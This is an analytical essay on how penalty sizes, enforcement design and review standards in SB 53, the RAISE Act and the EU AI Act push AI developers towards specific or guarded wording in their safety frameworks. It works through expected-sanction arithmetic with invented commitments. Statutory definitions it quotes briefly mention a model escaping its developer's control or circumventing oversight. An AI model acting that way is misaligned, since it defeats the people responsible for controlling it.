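# How penalties, the right to sue and review standards shape the wording of mandated AI safety frameworks

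## How a company's own safety document became enforceable

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds the most capable AI models explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from them. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the first American statute to require such a document, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

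AI safety frameworks began as company policy. A developer that ignored its own framework could damage its reputation, but no law specifically required it to comply. Since 1 January 2026, a large developer that departs from its framework breaks a California statute, and New York's equivalent takes effect a year later. Because the developer still writes the framework, it can lower its legal risk either by taking more care or by promising less.

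### What a commitment consists of

A commitment that an outsider can check has four parts: a trigger, an action, a deadline and someone who decides.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made one such commitment in a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it has since replaced. The commitment applied if Anthropic itself determined that a model needed a stricter tier of safeguards (the "ASL-3 Required Safeguards") but could not put them in place at once. Until they were ready, the company undertook to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The deadline is "promptly". The decision-maker is "we", and the sentence names no officer.

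To prove a breach, an outsider would have to know the day Anthropic reached its finding, the level of risk it considered acceptable, and how many days "promptly" allows. The sentence specifies none of these. Even so, a company that made the finding and then did nothing for six months would have broken the commitment on any sensible reading.

Specific wording states what the developer will do, what triggers it and when, so an outsider can tell whether the developer followed it. Guarded wording makes a provable breach less likely by adding qualifiers, reserving discretion, leaving things out or promising less. The Anthropic sentence falls between the two.

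### From voluntary policy to statute

Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, but no statute made that promise binding.

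California's legislators first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability and undergo annual independent audits, with penalties tied to the cost of the computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to implement the group's recommendations, and a bill analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*, called the result "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. In its findings, the legislature said that the major developers had already voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It therefore attached a legal duty to a kind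 of document that already existed.

New York followed a similar path with the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act). The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, omits the ban, closely follows the California statute and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's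 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The laws enacted in California and New York leave most of the substance to the company, whereas an earlier bill in each state specified more of it. This is why the wording of a company's framework matters so much.

The European Union's AI Act instead puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, whose reach or failures could significantly affect the European market, public safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four duties: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and misuse. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. None of them requires a provider to follow its own written framework. Written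 frameworks are introduced by the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

### Who must write one

Both American statutes define a large frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and whose corporate group had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the computing total. A developer that passes only the computing threshold must publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents, but need not write a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the definition excludes companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model.

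That leaves about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, which names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The estimate is rough, and the article also claims that no existing model reaches the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic publishing a framework specifically to comply.

The European rules cover more models than the American ones. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate models that fall below it. A provider may argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk category despite exceeding the threshold. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

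### What it must contain

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it approaches ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments, and the adequacy of the mitigations, when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
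5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and judging when a modified model calls for fresh disclosures;
7. securing unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) against tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that staff carry these processes out;
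10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

New York lists the same ten matters but introduces them differently. The California developer "describes how" it approaches them, while the New York developer "describes in detail how" it handles them. New York also lets an office in its Department of Financial Services make rules under the act, so a regulator could presumably define "in detail." California's statute contains no comparable general power.

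The fifth item on SB 53's list requires a developer only to describe how it approaches the use of third parties. Under that wording, a company that seldom uses them could apparently comply by describing that practice accurately. Several commentators make the list sound more demanding than it is. Brookings, for instance, says the frameworks must "include independent assessments". The annual independent audit in SB 1047 was among the provisions left out of SB 53.

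### Two duties that pull apart

The central requirement of both statutes is that a large frontier developer "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. This creates two duties. The content duty is to cover the matters listed in the statute, and New York also specifies how detailed the coverage must be. The adherence duty is to do what the developer's own framework commits it to do. Both statutes penalise a failure to meet either duty.

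A developer breaks the content duty if its published framework omits how it secures model weights, even if its security is excellent. If a developer promises in its framework to get an outside test before every release, skipping one breaks the adherence duty, even if that test would have found nothing.

The content duty gives a developer a reason to write more. The adherence duty gives it a reason to write less, because each extra promise is another it can break. A careful company that wrote down everything it does would be at greater risk of a violation than a careless one that wrote down little. How strongly the adherence duty discourages detail depends on the enforcement design, which has three parts.

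In both states, a company that breaches its framework can face a civil penalty, which is a sum that a court orders it to pay to the state without a criminal conviction. California caps this penalty at $1 million per violation. The attorney general sues for the breach, and neither frontier statute gives private parties a right of action, which would let people or organisations other than the government sue. A reviewer may check the developer's adherence to its framework or the framework's adequacy. An adherence review compares the developer's conduct with the text, while an adequacy review considers whether the framework is good enough for the risk. A developer that promises one modest test a year, and runs it, passes an adherence review but might well fail an adequacy review.

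### Five ways to guard a commitment

The following commitment is an invention, written to be as specific as possible:

> Within 24 hours of a test result above our biological-weapons threshold, the chief safety officer will suspend outside access to the model until an independent laboratory confirms that the safeguards work.

A cautious lawyer could guard it in at least five ways. These rewrites are illustrations too, and come from no company's framework.

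| Way of guarding | The commitment, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Adding a qualifier | "Within 24 hours of a test result above our biological-weapons threshold, the chief safety officer will take reasonable steps to suspend outside access, where practicable." |
| Reserving discretion | "After a test result above our biological-weapons threshold, the chief safety officer will weigh all relevant circumstances and may suspend outside access." |
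| Leaving it out | "We test every model against our biological-weapons threshold." (Nothing follows about what happens next.) |
| Promising less | "Within 30 days of a test result above our biological-weapons threshold, the chief safety officer will send the board a memorandum about it." |
| Moving it elsewhere | "We maintain procedures for test results above our biological-weapons threshold." (The 24-hour rule now stands in a separate voluntary policy.) |

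With the qualifier, an attorney general has to argue about what was practicable instead of pointing to a missed deadline. A developer that did nothing would still lose. Wording that gives an officer discretion protects the developer more, because an officer who weighs the circumstances and leaves the model online has complied.

The content duty's third of ten topics is the use of mitigations based on test results, so a framework that omitted the subject entirely would be defective. A few general sentences may be enough in California, but New York's duty to describe "in detail" presumably leaves less room for them.

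Unlike the others, the lower promise is fully specific. It has a trigger, an action, a deadline and a named officer, and any outsider with access to the board's papers could check it. Anyone who judged frameworks by counting vague words would give it a perfect score, even though it does very little for safety.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to serve as its document under the statute and announced that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), states in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and that the company deals with statutory definitions such as SB 53's in separate compliance frameworks. It is unclear whether this exempts the voluntary policy from SB 53's requirement that a company follow its own framework.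 The statute defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so an attorney general could argue that any such document counts, whatever its title. The company could answer that the requirement applies only to the framework it published to satisfy the statute. Either way, promises in the voluntary policy keep some legal weight, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about the management of catastrophic risk, whether or not they appear in the framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

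Anthropic says it keeps a separate voluntary policy to reflect what it believes best practice to be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it, so the split does not prove evasion. A company may reasonably want one document in which it can set ambitious goals and fall short of them. Some guarded wording also reflects a lack of knowledge, and inventing a precise rule to satisfy a regulator would not make a developer safer. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic admits that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

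This makes the effect of the new laws hard to judge from wording alone. Anthropic argued in support of SB 53 that, once the law is in force, companies can no longer abandon their commitments "quietly". Brookings asks whether the companion reports that developers must publish with each new model will "drift toward boilerplate". Both outcomes are possible under the same statute, perhaps even in the same company. It is unclear when legal force makes a developer act more carefully rather than just write more carefully.

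## The drafting decision as a calculation

Economists have a standard way of working out when a penalty changes behaviour, and with one alteration it fits a company that drafts its own duties. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated an offence as an ordinary choice. A person commits it if he expects more from it than from spending his time and money some other way. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery. He wrote the expected value of an offence as

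> p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, f the punishment, Y what the offender gains, and U the satisfaction (economists say "utility") that he gets from a given income. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of p and f matters. A 1% chance of a $100 million fine deters him exactly as much as a certain fine of $1 million. Becker concluded that, unless offenders positively like risk, a state can save on police and courts by convicting few people and fining them heavily.

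In Becker's model of crime, the offender cannot change the law. But a frontier developer writes much of the rule that it may later break, so it can lower p, the probability of being caught and penalized, by rewording a sentence.

### From a promise to an expected sanction

For a framework it helps to split p into three parts:

> Expected sanction = chance of departing from the text × chance of detection and suit × chance that the reviewer finds a breach × loss if it does

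This example compares the hypothetical promise to suspend outside access within 24 hours of a bad test result with the rewrite that adds "reasonable steps" and "where practicable". The assumptions below cover a single year, and the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Specific promise | Guarded promise |
|---|---|---|
| Developer departs from the text | 20% | 5% |
| Someone detects it and sues | 25% | 25% |
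| Reviewer finds a breach | 80% | 20% |
| All three happen | 4% | 0.25% |

The developer behaves identically in both columns. If it suspends access after 30 hours, it has broken the specific promise but probably not the guarded one. The 80% and the 20% reflect how much easier it is to prove a missed deadline than a breach of the guarded promise. Using 25% in both columns slightly favors the specific promise, because an enforcer may not bother to sue over the guarded one if it expects to lose.

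The last step is to multiply by the loss.

| Loss after a finding | Specific promise | Guarded promise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $40,000 | $2,500 | $37,500 |
| $30 million | $1.2 million | $75,000 | $1.125 million |
| $600 million | $24 million | $1.5 million | $22.5 million |

The first row uses California's maximum. The $30 million figure was the maximum for a repeat violation in an earlier version of the RAISE Act, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, and $600 million is 3% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. A real loss would also include legal fees and damage to the company's reputation. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) warns that the California maximum may be trivial compared with the revenues of the companies it applies to. The gap in the first row is even smaller, and might not cover the lawyers'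 time for proposing the change.

### When vagueness carries its own risk

So far nobody has penalised guarded wording for being guarded. Now suppose that a reviewer may also find a text too vague to satisfy the content duty, and that this finding costs the developer as much as a breach would. Call the loss L and the chance of the finding v, and assume that specific wording runs no such risk. The expected sanctions become:

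> Specific: 4% × L
>
> Guarded: 0.25% × L + v × L

The two expected losses are equal when 0.25% + v = 4%, or v = 3.75%. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the loss, L, because L appears in every term and divides out. Guarded wording is legally riskier once a finding of vagueness is more than 3.75% likely. If v is 10%, the specific promise lowers the developer's expected loss by $62,500 when L is $1 million and by $37.5 million when L is $600 million.

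The reviewer's tests therefore determine which wording the legal incentive favors, and the size of the penalty determines how strong that incentive is relative to the company's other goals. If a legislature raised the penalty from $1 million to $600 million but left v at zero, the legal reward for guarded wording would be 600 times as large.

The 3.75% includes the chance that anyone challenges the wording. If only one vague framework in four led to a case, the reviewer would have to rule against 15% of the frameworks that came up. But vagueness is much easier to detect than misconduct. An attorney general can find "where practicable" by reading the company's website, but needs internal logs or a whistleblower to learn that a model stayed online for 30 hours.

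The assumption of equal losses has some basis in California law. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 describes a single civil-penalty provision covering both kinds of failure. Reputational damage could still differ a good deal, since breaking a safety promise probably looks worse than writing one badly. If a finding of vagueness does half as much damage as a breach, the break-even point doubles to 7.5%. If the reviewer asks for a better draft and imposes no penalty, v hardly matters.

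L may also fail to divide out if reviewers react to its size. Becker suggested that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the punishment is severe. A court that could impose $600 million might demand clearer proof than one that could impose $1 million, and an enforcer would have more trouble supplying that proof if it could rely only on the words "reasonable steps".

Nobody can yet estimate v reliably. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 does not require a company's commitments to meet any standard of sufficiency. If that is right, v may be close to zero in California. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, says more cautiously that what counts as a violation of a developer's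 own framework "remains legally unclear".

### What specific wording earns

Being specific also benefits a company, and it should accept the extra legal risk whenever the annual benefit is worth more than (3.75% − v) × L. If v is zero, the benefit must exceed $37,500 for a loss of $1 million, or $22.5 million for a loss of $600 million.

The best-documented benefit is internal discipline. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is a personal account of Anthropic's policy by Holden Karnofsky, who led its latest rewrite. He believes the policy led the company to make its models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) than it otherwise would have, at least for requests about chemical and biological weapons. The work involved many departments. Engineers had to build filters into live systems, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests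 the filters blocked, and partners who sold access to the models had to run the same protections. Because the company had declared the goal publicly, anyone whose decision endangered it met resistance. Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal deserved all that effort, and he is describing his own employer, but his explanation is plausible.

He also describes a problem with unclear goals. Wording that leaves a court unsure what a company must do can also confuse the company's own engineers. Anthropic, for example, had committed itself to a standard called ASL-3 security. Some staff took this to mean that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the model's weights, while others thought the standard was lower.

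The value of trust is harder to estimate. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the earlier policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims but that he had seen few tangible specifics. If the commenters are right, explicit promises won Anthropic goodwill, and some of it turned into resentment when the company removed them. A developer ought to consider the risk of such resentment before it promises anything precise. GovAI, commenting on the same revision, thought it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow.

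Sales could depend on the same trust. A hospital that wants to know what happens after a bad test result learns more from a 24-hour rule than from a promise to take "reasonable steps".

A company that keeps a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic does, can earn these benefits through that policy, so they are less useful for predicting how it will word its compliance framework.

### Lowering the risk through conduct

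The developer can also reduce the expected sanction without editing the text, by keeping its promise more often. This lowers the first number in the chain.

Suppose that the developer halves its departures from the specific promise, from 20% to 10%. Its expected sanction falls from 4% of the loss to 2%, which saves $20,000 if the loss is $1 million, $600,000 if it is $30 million and $12 million if it is $600 million. Suppose also that the improvement requires an on-call team that can cut off access overnight and costs $500,000 a year. The team pays for itself at the two larger losses, but at $1 million the legal savings alone don't justify it.

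Under the guarded promise, the same team would be a poor investment even with a loss of $30 million, because the expected sanction is only $75,000 and perfect compliance could save no more than that. Each percentage point of extra reliability is worth one hundredth of the loss, multiplied by the chance of detection and suit and by the chance that the reviewer finds a breach. For a $30 million loss, that is $60,000 under the specific promise and $15,000 under the guarded one. Guarding the text therefore lowers the developer's legal risk, but it also removes three-quarters of the legal reward for being more reliable.

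Rewording the promise is also usually cheaper than an on-call team. To bring the specific promise's legal risk down to that of the guarded one through conduct alone, the developer would have to cut its departures from 20% to 1.25%. If v is zero and the developer cares only about legal risk, it will reword the promise before improving its conduct. A serious prospect of losing over vagueness makes rewording expensive, and better conduct starts to look like a sensible thing to spend money on.

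A developer can also lower its expected sanction by promising less, which only an adequacy review could catch. Under the version that requires only a memorandum to the board within 30 days, v is zero and almost any company could comply. If the developer missed the deadline in 1% of years, the expected sanction would be 1% × 25% × 80%, or 0.2% of the loss, which is lower than under either of the other versions.

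Pressure can also affect how a company judges whether its duty to suspend access applies. That duty begins with a test result above a threshold, and people inside the company decide what the result means. Anthropic's previous policy would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown if the company had declared that a model had crossed certain lines. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" under that policy to conclude that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Still, a developer that fears breaching a strict promise has a motive to decide that the promise does not yet apply, and an outsider who sees no breach cannot easily tell this apart from good compliance.

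Precise wording may suggest that a company keeps its promises, though not reliably. A developer that departs from the specific promise in only 5% of years faces an expected sanction of 1% of the loss rather than 4%, so a company that keeps its promises risks less by being precise. A company that expects nobody to enforce its promises also risks little. Stelling and colleagues found that, on 16 of their 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five they considered the leading developers. One explanation they offer is that such companies face less pressure to carry out what they publish.

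### Uncertain standards

Becker's p is a single chance of conviction per offence. In practice the chance of liability often rises as conduct gets worse, and under a vague rule nobody knows exactly where it starts to rise. Calfee and Craswell (1985) modelled this in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the economics bureau of the US Federal Trade Commission, and followed it with a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

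In the working paper a company chooses a level of risk, x. Their example is the chance that sparks from a railway set fire to the neighbouring fields. More risk saves the railway money, which gives it a benefit B(x). The law allows risk up to some limit, but the limit is something like "reasonable care", so the railway learns where it lay only when a court rules. F(x) is the probability that the court sets the limit below x and holds the railway liable. If the fine is a fixed sum K, the railway's expected payoff is

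> B(x) − K × F(x)

A firm adds risk until the next small saving equals K × F′(x), where F′(x) is the rate at which the chance of liability rises with the risk x. The fine therefore discourages extra risk only to the extent that the risk makes liability more likely. If a railway faces a 90% chance of liability however careful it is, the fine gives it no reason to be careful.

When the payment equals the full harm, instead of a fixed sum, uncertainty has two opposing effects on how much care a company takes. The company may escape liability, which encourages it to take too little care. But a little extra care also improves its chance of paying nothing, which can push it to take more care than society would want. Calfee and Craswell showed that the second effect can outweigh the first even if courts are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient. So the traditional rule for setting penalties,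 which divides the harm by the probability of punishment, holds only in special cases. Craswell (1999) came to a similar conclusion about two of the penalty regimes he compared in *Deterrence and Damages*.

Unlike the railway, a developer can change F through the wording of its promise, and different wordings produce very different curves. Let x be the number of hours before the developer suspends access. Under the 24-hour rule, the chance of liability is close to zero at 23 hours and jumps at 25. The company has a strong reason to meet the deadline, no legal reason to act in two hours rather than twenty, and, if the penalty is fixed, little reason to hurry once it is late. Under "reasonable steps, where practicable", the chance of liability climbs gradually, so a company that is already two days late still gains by acting today rather than next week. A nervous company might act sooner than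 any court would have required. If the officer merely "may suspend outside access", the curve is nearly flat, and the company has hardly any legal reason to act.

### How far to trust the arithmetic

The model requires only that drafters change their wording in the predicted direction when the stakes change noticeably. Probably nobody at an AI company multiplies these numbers, and Becker said that his approach did not assume perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". But a loss of $1 million may be too small for anyone to notice, and habit or another company's template could easily determine the wording.

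A more worrying assumption is that the company acts as a single decision-maker. A lawyer may take the blame for a lost case and get no credit for the trust or discipline that a clear promise brings. Suppose the lawyer counts every dollar of legal loss as five. When the loss is $1 million, guarded wording then appears to save $187,500 instead of $37,500, so a benefit between those two amounts no longer justifies the specific promise. The break-even point stays at 3.75%, because the lawyer's caution multiplies every term equally. In this model a cautious lawyer has the same effect as a bigger penalty, and would push the company towards specific wording if v were high enough. Calfee and Craswell found that aversion to risk strengthens the tendency to take too much care when a company must pay for the full harm. But their company could reduce its legal risk only by being more careful, while a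 developer's lawyers can also reduce it by qualifying the wording.

Lawyers may not stay cautious, either. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, and that a regulator can counter this by clarifying the law or by repeating that it remains ambiguous. The article is about legal uncertainty in general, so applying it to frameworks is a guess, but advisers might learn which phrases never lead to a case and recommend them with growing confidence.

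The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. In a summary of their work for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), legal scholars Baker and Raskolnikov observe that firms rarely know their chance of detection precisely. Developers have even less to go on under a new statute. The 3.75% depends on invented inputs. With the guarded column unchanged, the figure would be 7.75% if the developer departed from the specific promise in 40% of years, and 0.75% if it did so in 5%. L still cancels if the inputs change, so long as the losses from the two findings rise together and the probabilities do not change with those losses.

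The example also leaves out reviewers' mistakes. A developer that took reasonable steps may still lose because the reviewer has a different idea of what is reasonable. Guarded wording exposes it to this risk far more than a 24-hour deadline does. For mistakes alone to cancel the 3.75-point advantage, someone would have to sue in a quarter of the years in which the developer complied, and the reviewer would have to get about 16% of those cases wrong, which seems high. Yet Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, find it unsurprising that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. Some developers may choose a precise promise for the same reason, even where a vaguer one would be slightly safer by this calculation.

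## How large the penalty is

Lawmakers have set very different maximum penalties, and California's is the lowest. The penalty section of SB 53, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies when a developer fails to publish or send a document that meets the statute, makes a forbidden false or misleading statement, fails to report a safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework.

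| Law | Maximum, first violation | Maximum, later violations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million | $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | $10 million | $30 million | Replaced before taking effect |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | Enacted in 2026 |
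| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 10% of the cost of training compute | 30% of that cost | Vetoed in 2024 |

The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) lists the same four failures as California and also scales the penalty to severity. Illinois adopted New York's penalty amounts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois penalises one more failure, not obtaining a required outside audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law.

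The European ceiling, by contrast, grows with the company's turnover. The European Commission's *Article 101* (2026) sets it at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum therefore applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* interprets turnover as the whole corporate group's, so a small AI subsidiary of a very large company would face a very large ceiling.

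In the earlier example of a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum is $600 million. That is 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation and 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. The company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes and $600 million about every 11 days.

The ratio of 600 to 1 compares Europe's maximum fine with the penalty for a single violation in California, and a Californian case might involve many. The two penalties also apply to different conduct. The AI Act doesn't directly require a provider to follow its own framework, so the Commission could not impose $600 million merely because a company missed a deadline it had set itself. It would have to find that the provider had infringed the Act, intentionally or negligently. California's penalty section doesn't require fault for a breach of the framework, so on its wording a developer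 could be penalized for an accidental lapse.

SB 1047 would have tied the penalty to the model instead of the company. Its ceilings were 10% and 30% of the model's compute cost, according to both the Future of Privacy Forum and *SB 53* (September 2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the ceilings would have started at about $10 million and $30 million, the sums New York's legislature first chose for the RAISE Act. For a $1 billion training run, they would have been $100 million and $300 million.

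According to the committee, however, these penalties applied only if a model killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A developer that missed a deadline but hurt nobody would apparently not have faced them.

At least one version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a June draft, also addressed wording by requiring a safety protocol detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. In the earlier calculation, this draft would have raised both the loss and v, the chance of losing a case over vagueness. SB 53 has a much lower penalty, which reduces both the pressure to behave well and the temptation to write vaguely. It also requires the developer only to describe its approach, so it lacks the rule that would have made vague writing risky.

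### What the cuts changed

The enacted section of SB 53 has no $10 million penalty tier, though some summaries mention one. The figure probably comes from a draft. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis from July, describes a penalty scale that depended on what the developer knew and how much danger it created.

| Type of violation | July 2025 draft | Enacted maximum |
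|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, and nothing for a first violation cured within 30 days of notice | $1 million |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk | $1 million, then $10 million for repeats | $1 million |

The committee's September analysis lists the reduction from $10 million to $1 million among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The cut was large for the worst repeat offences, but the new flat maximum is higher than the draft's for most of the breaches that a framework's drafter would worry about. If a developer promised to suspend access to a model within 24 hours but knowingly left it online for 30, and the delay created no material risk, the draft would have limited the penalty to $100,000. The enacted law allows up to $1 million, although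 a court that has to consider severity would presumably impose much less. The enacted section also has no 30-day period to correct a mistake.

Compared with the July draft, the final version of SB 53 may give lawyers slightly more reason to word routine promises cautiously and less reason to worry about repeated, knowing and dangerous breaches, which seems backwards if the aim is safety.

New York's amended RAISE Act cut both maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million. In the earlier example, guarded wording lowered the expected sanction by 3.75% of the loss. For a repeat violation, that advantage falls from $1.125 million a year to $112,500. The reward for better conduct also falls by 90%, so the hypothetical on-call team, which cost $500,000 a year, would now save $60,000 in expected penalties instead of $600,000.

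### Counting violations

A maximum penalty "per violation" limits the total only if it is clear what counts as one violation. SB 53's penalty section doesn't define the word, which leaves a court to decide. Any developer that had its framework ready when the statute took effect must have written it without a ruling on this question under the new law.

Suppose a developer promises an outside test before every release. It skips the test for four models, keeps each on the market for 90 days, and falsely states in each model's transparency report that it followed its framework.

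| What counts as a violation | Number | California maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The broken commitment | 1 | $1 million |
| Each untested model | 4 | $4 million |
| Each untested model and each false statement | 8 | $8 million |
| Each untested model on each day | 360 | $360 million |

The statute penalises a developer that "makes a statement" or fails to report "an incident", which suggests that each statement and each incident is a separate violation. The wording is less clear about how to count a developer's failures to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". A company could argue that it has one framework and failed to comply with it once. An attorney general could reply that a promise about every release is a new promise at each release, which seems the more natural reading.

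A daily count is harder to defend in this example, because the developer promised to act before release and broke that promise on the day each model came out. A daily count better fits a continuing duty, such as a duty to suspend access, which a company arguably breaches for as long as the model stays online. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois bill allowed daily penalties for missed disclosure deadlines. If Illinois legislators thought a daily count had to be written into the law, the lack of such wording in California's law is evidence against one there, but only weak evidence, because another state's bill shows little about what California's legislators intended.

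New York has a further problem, because the maximum penalty for a violation depends on whether it is the "first" or a "subsequent" one. For all eight violations in the example, brought in a single lawsuit, the total maximum would be $22 million if only one of them can be the first, or $8 million if "subsequent" means a violation after an earlier finding.

In practice, severity may matter more than the number of violations. A judge who accepted 360 violations could set the penalty at $10,000 each, for a total of $3.6 million, which is less than the maximum for four violations. But a company negotiating a settlement has to consider the worst case, so a large count still helps the attorney general.

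Counting also changes the drafting calculation. A promise about each model and each deadline creates separate events that an enforcer can add up. "We maintain procedures for outside testing" creates perhaps one. The earlier break-even point of 3.75% assumed that a breach of the specific promise, a breach of the guarded promise and a finding of vagueness all cost the same. Now suppose that a breach of the specific promise counts as four violations at the full price, while the other two findings count as one each:

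> Specific: 4% × 4L = 16% × L
>
> Guarded: 0.25% × L + v × L
>
> Break-even: v = 15.75%

A reviewer would have to be about four times as likely to penalise vagueness before a specific promise became safer than a vague one. A legislature could avoid this side effect by counting all related lapses as a single violation. It could also count a vague description once for each model it covers, which would raise the penalty for vagueness too.

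### Whether $1 million is too small

The argument that California's maximum penalty is too small rests mostly on arithmetic. The maximum for a single violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. Such a company takes in about $55 million a day, and skipping one test might bring a release forward by several days. If the earlier release is worth even 2% of a day's revenue, the company gains more than it would lose to the maximum penalty, even if the violation is certain to be discovered. The company would also have little to gain from rewording its framework to avoid so small a penalty.

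Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) takes the opposite view, calling $1 million "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage "proactive compliance and documentation". That is hard to accept given the penalty's size relative to revenue, but it becomes more plausible if the penalty is only a small part of what a company loses when an attorney general brings a case.

The other losses could be large. An investigation takes up the time of lawyers, executives and the engineers who have to find old logs. Customers may read about it and choose a competitor. Investors may also react, and a 1% fall in the value of a $500 billion company would be a loss of $5 billion. But a share price can recover, and investors might ignore a fine of this size. A court order to withdraw a model could be worse than any of these. A model that brings in half of the company's $20 billion annual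 revenue earns about $27 million a day.

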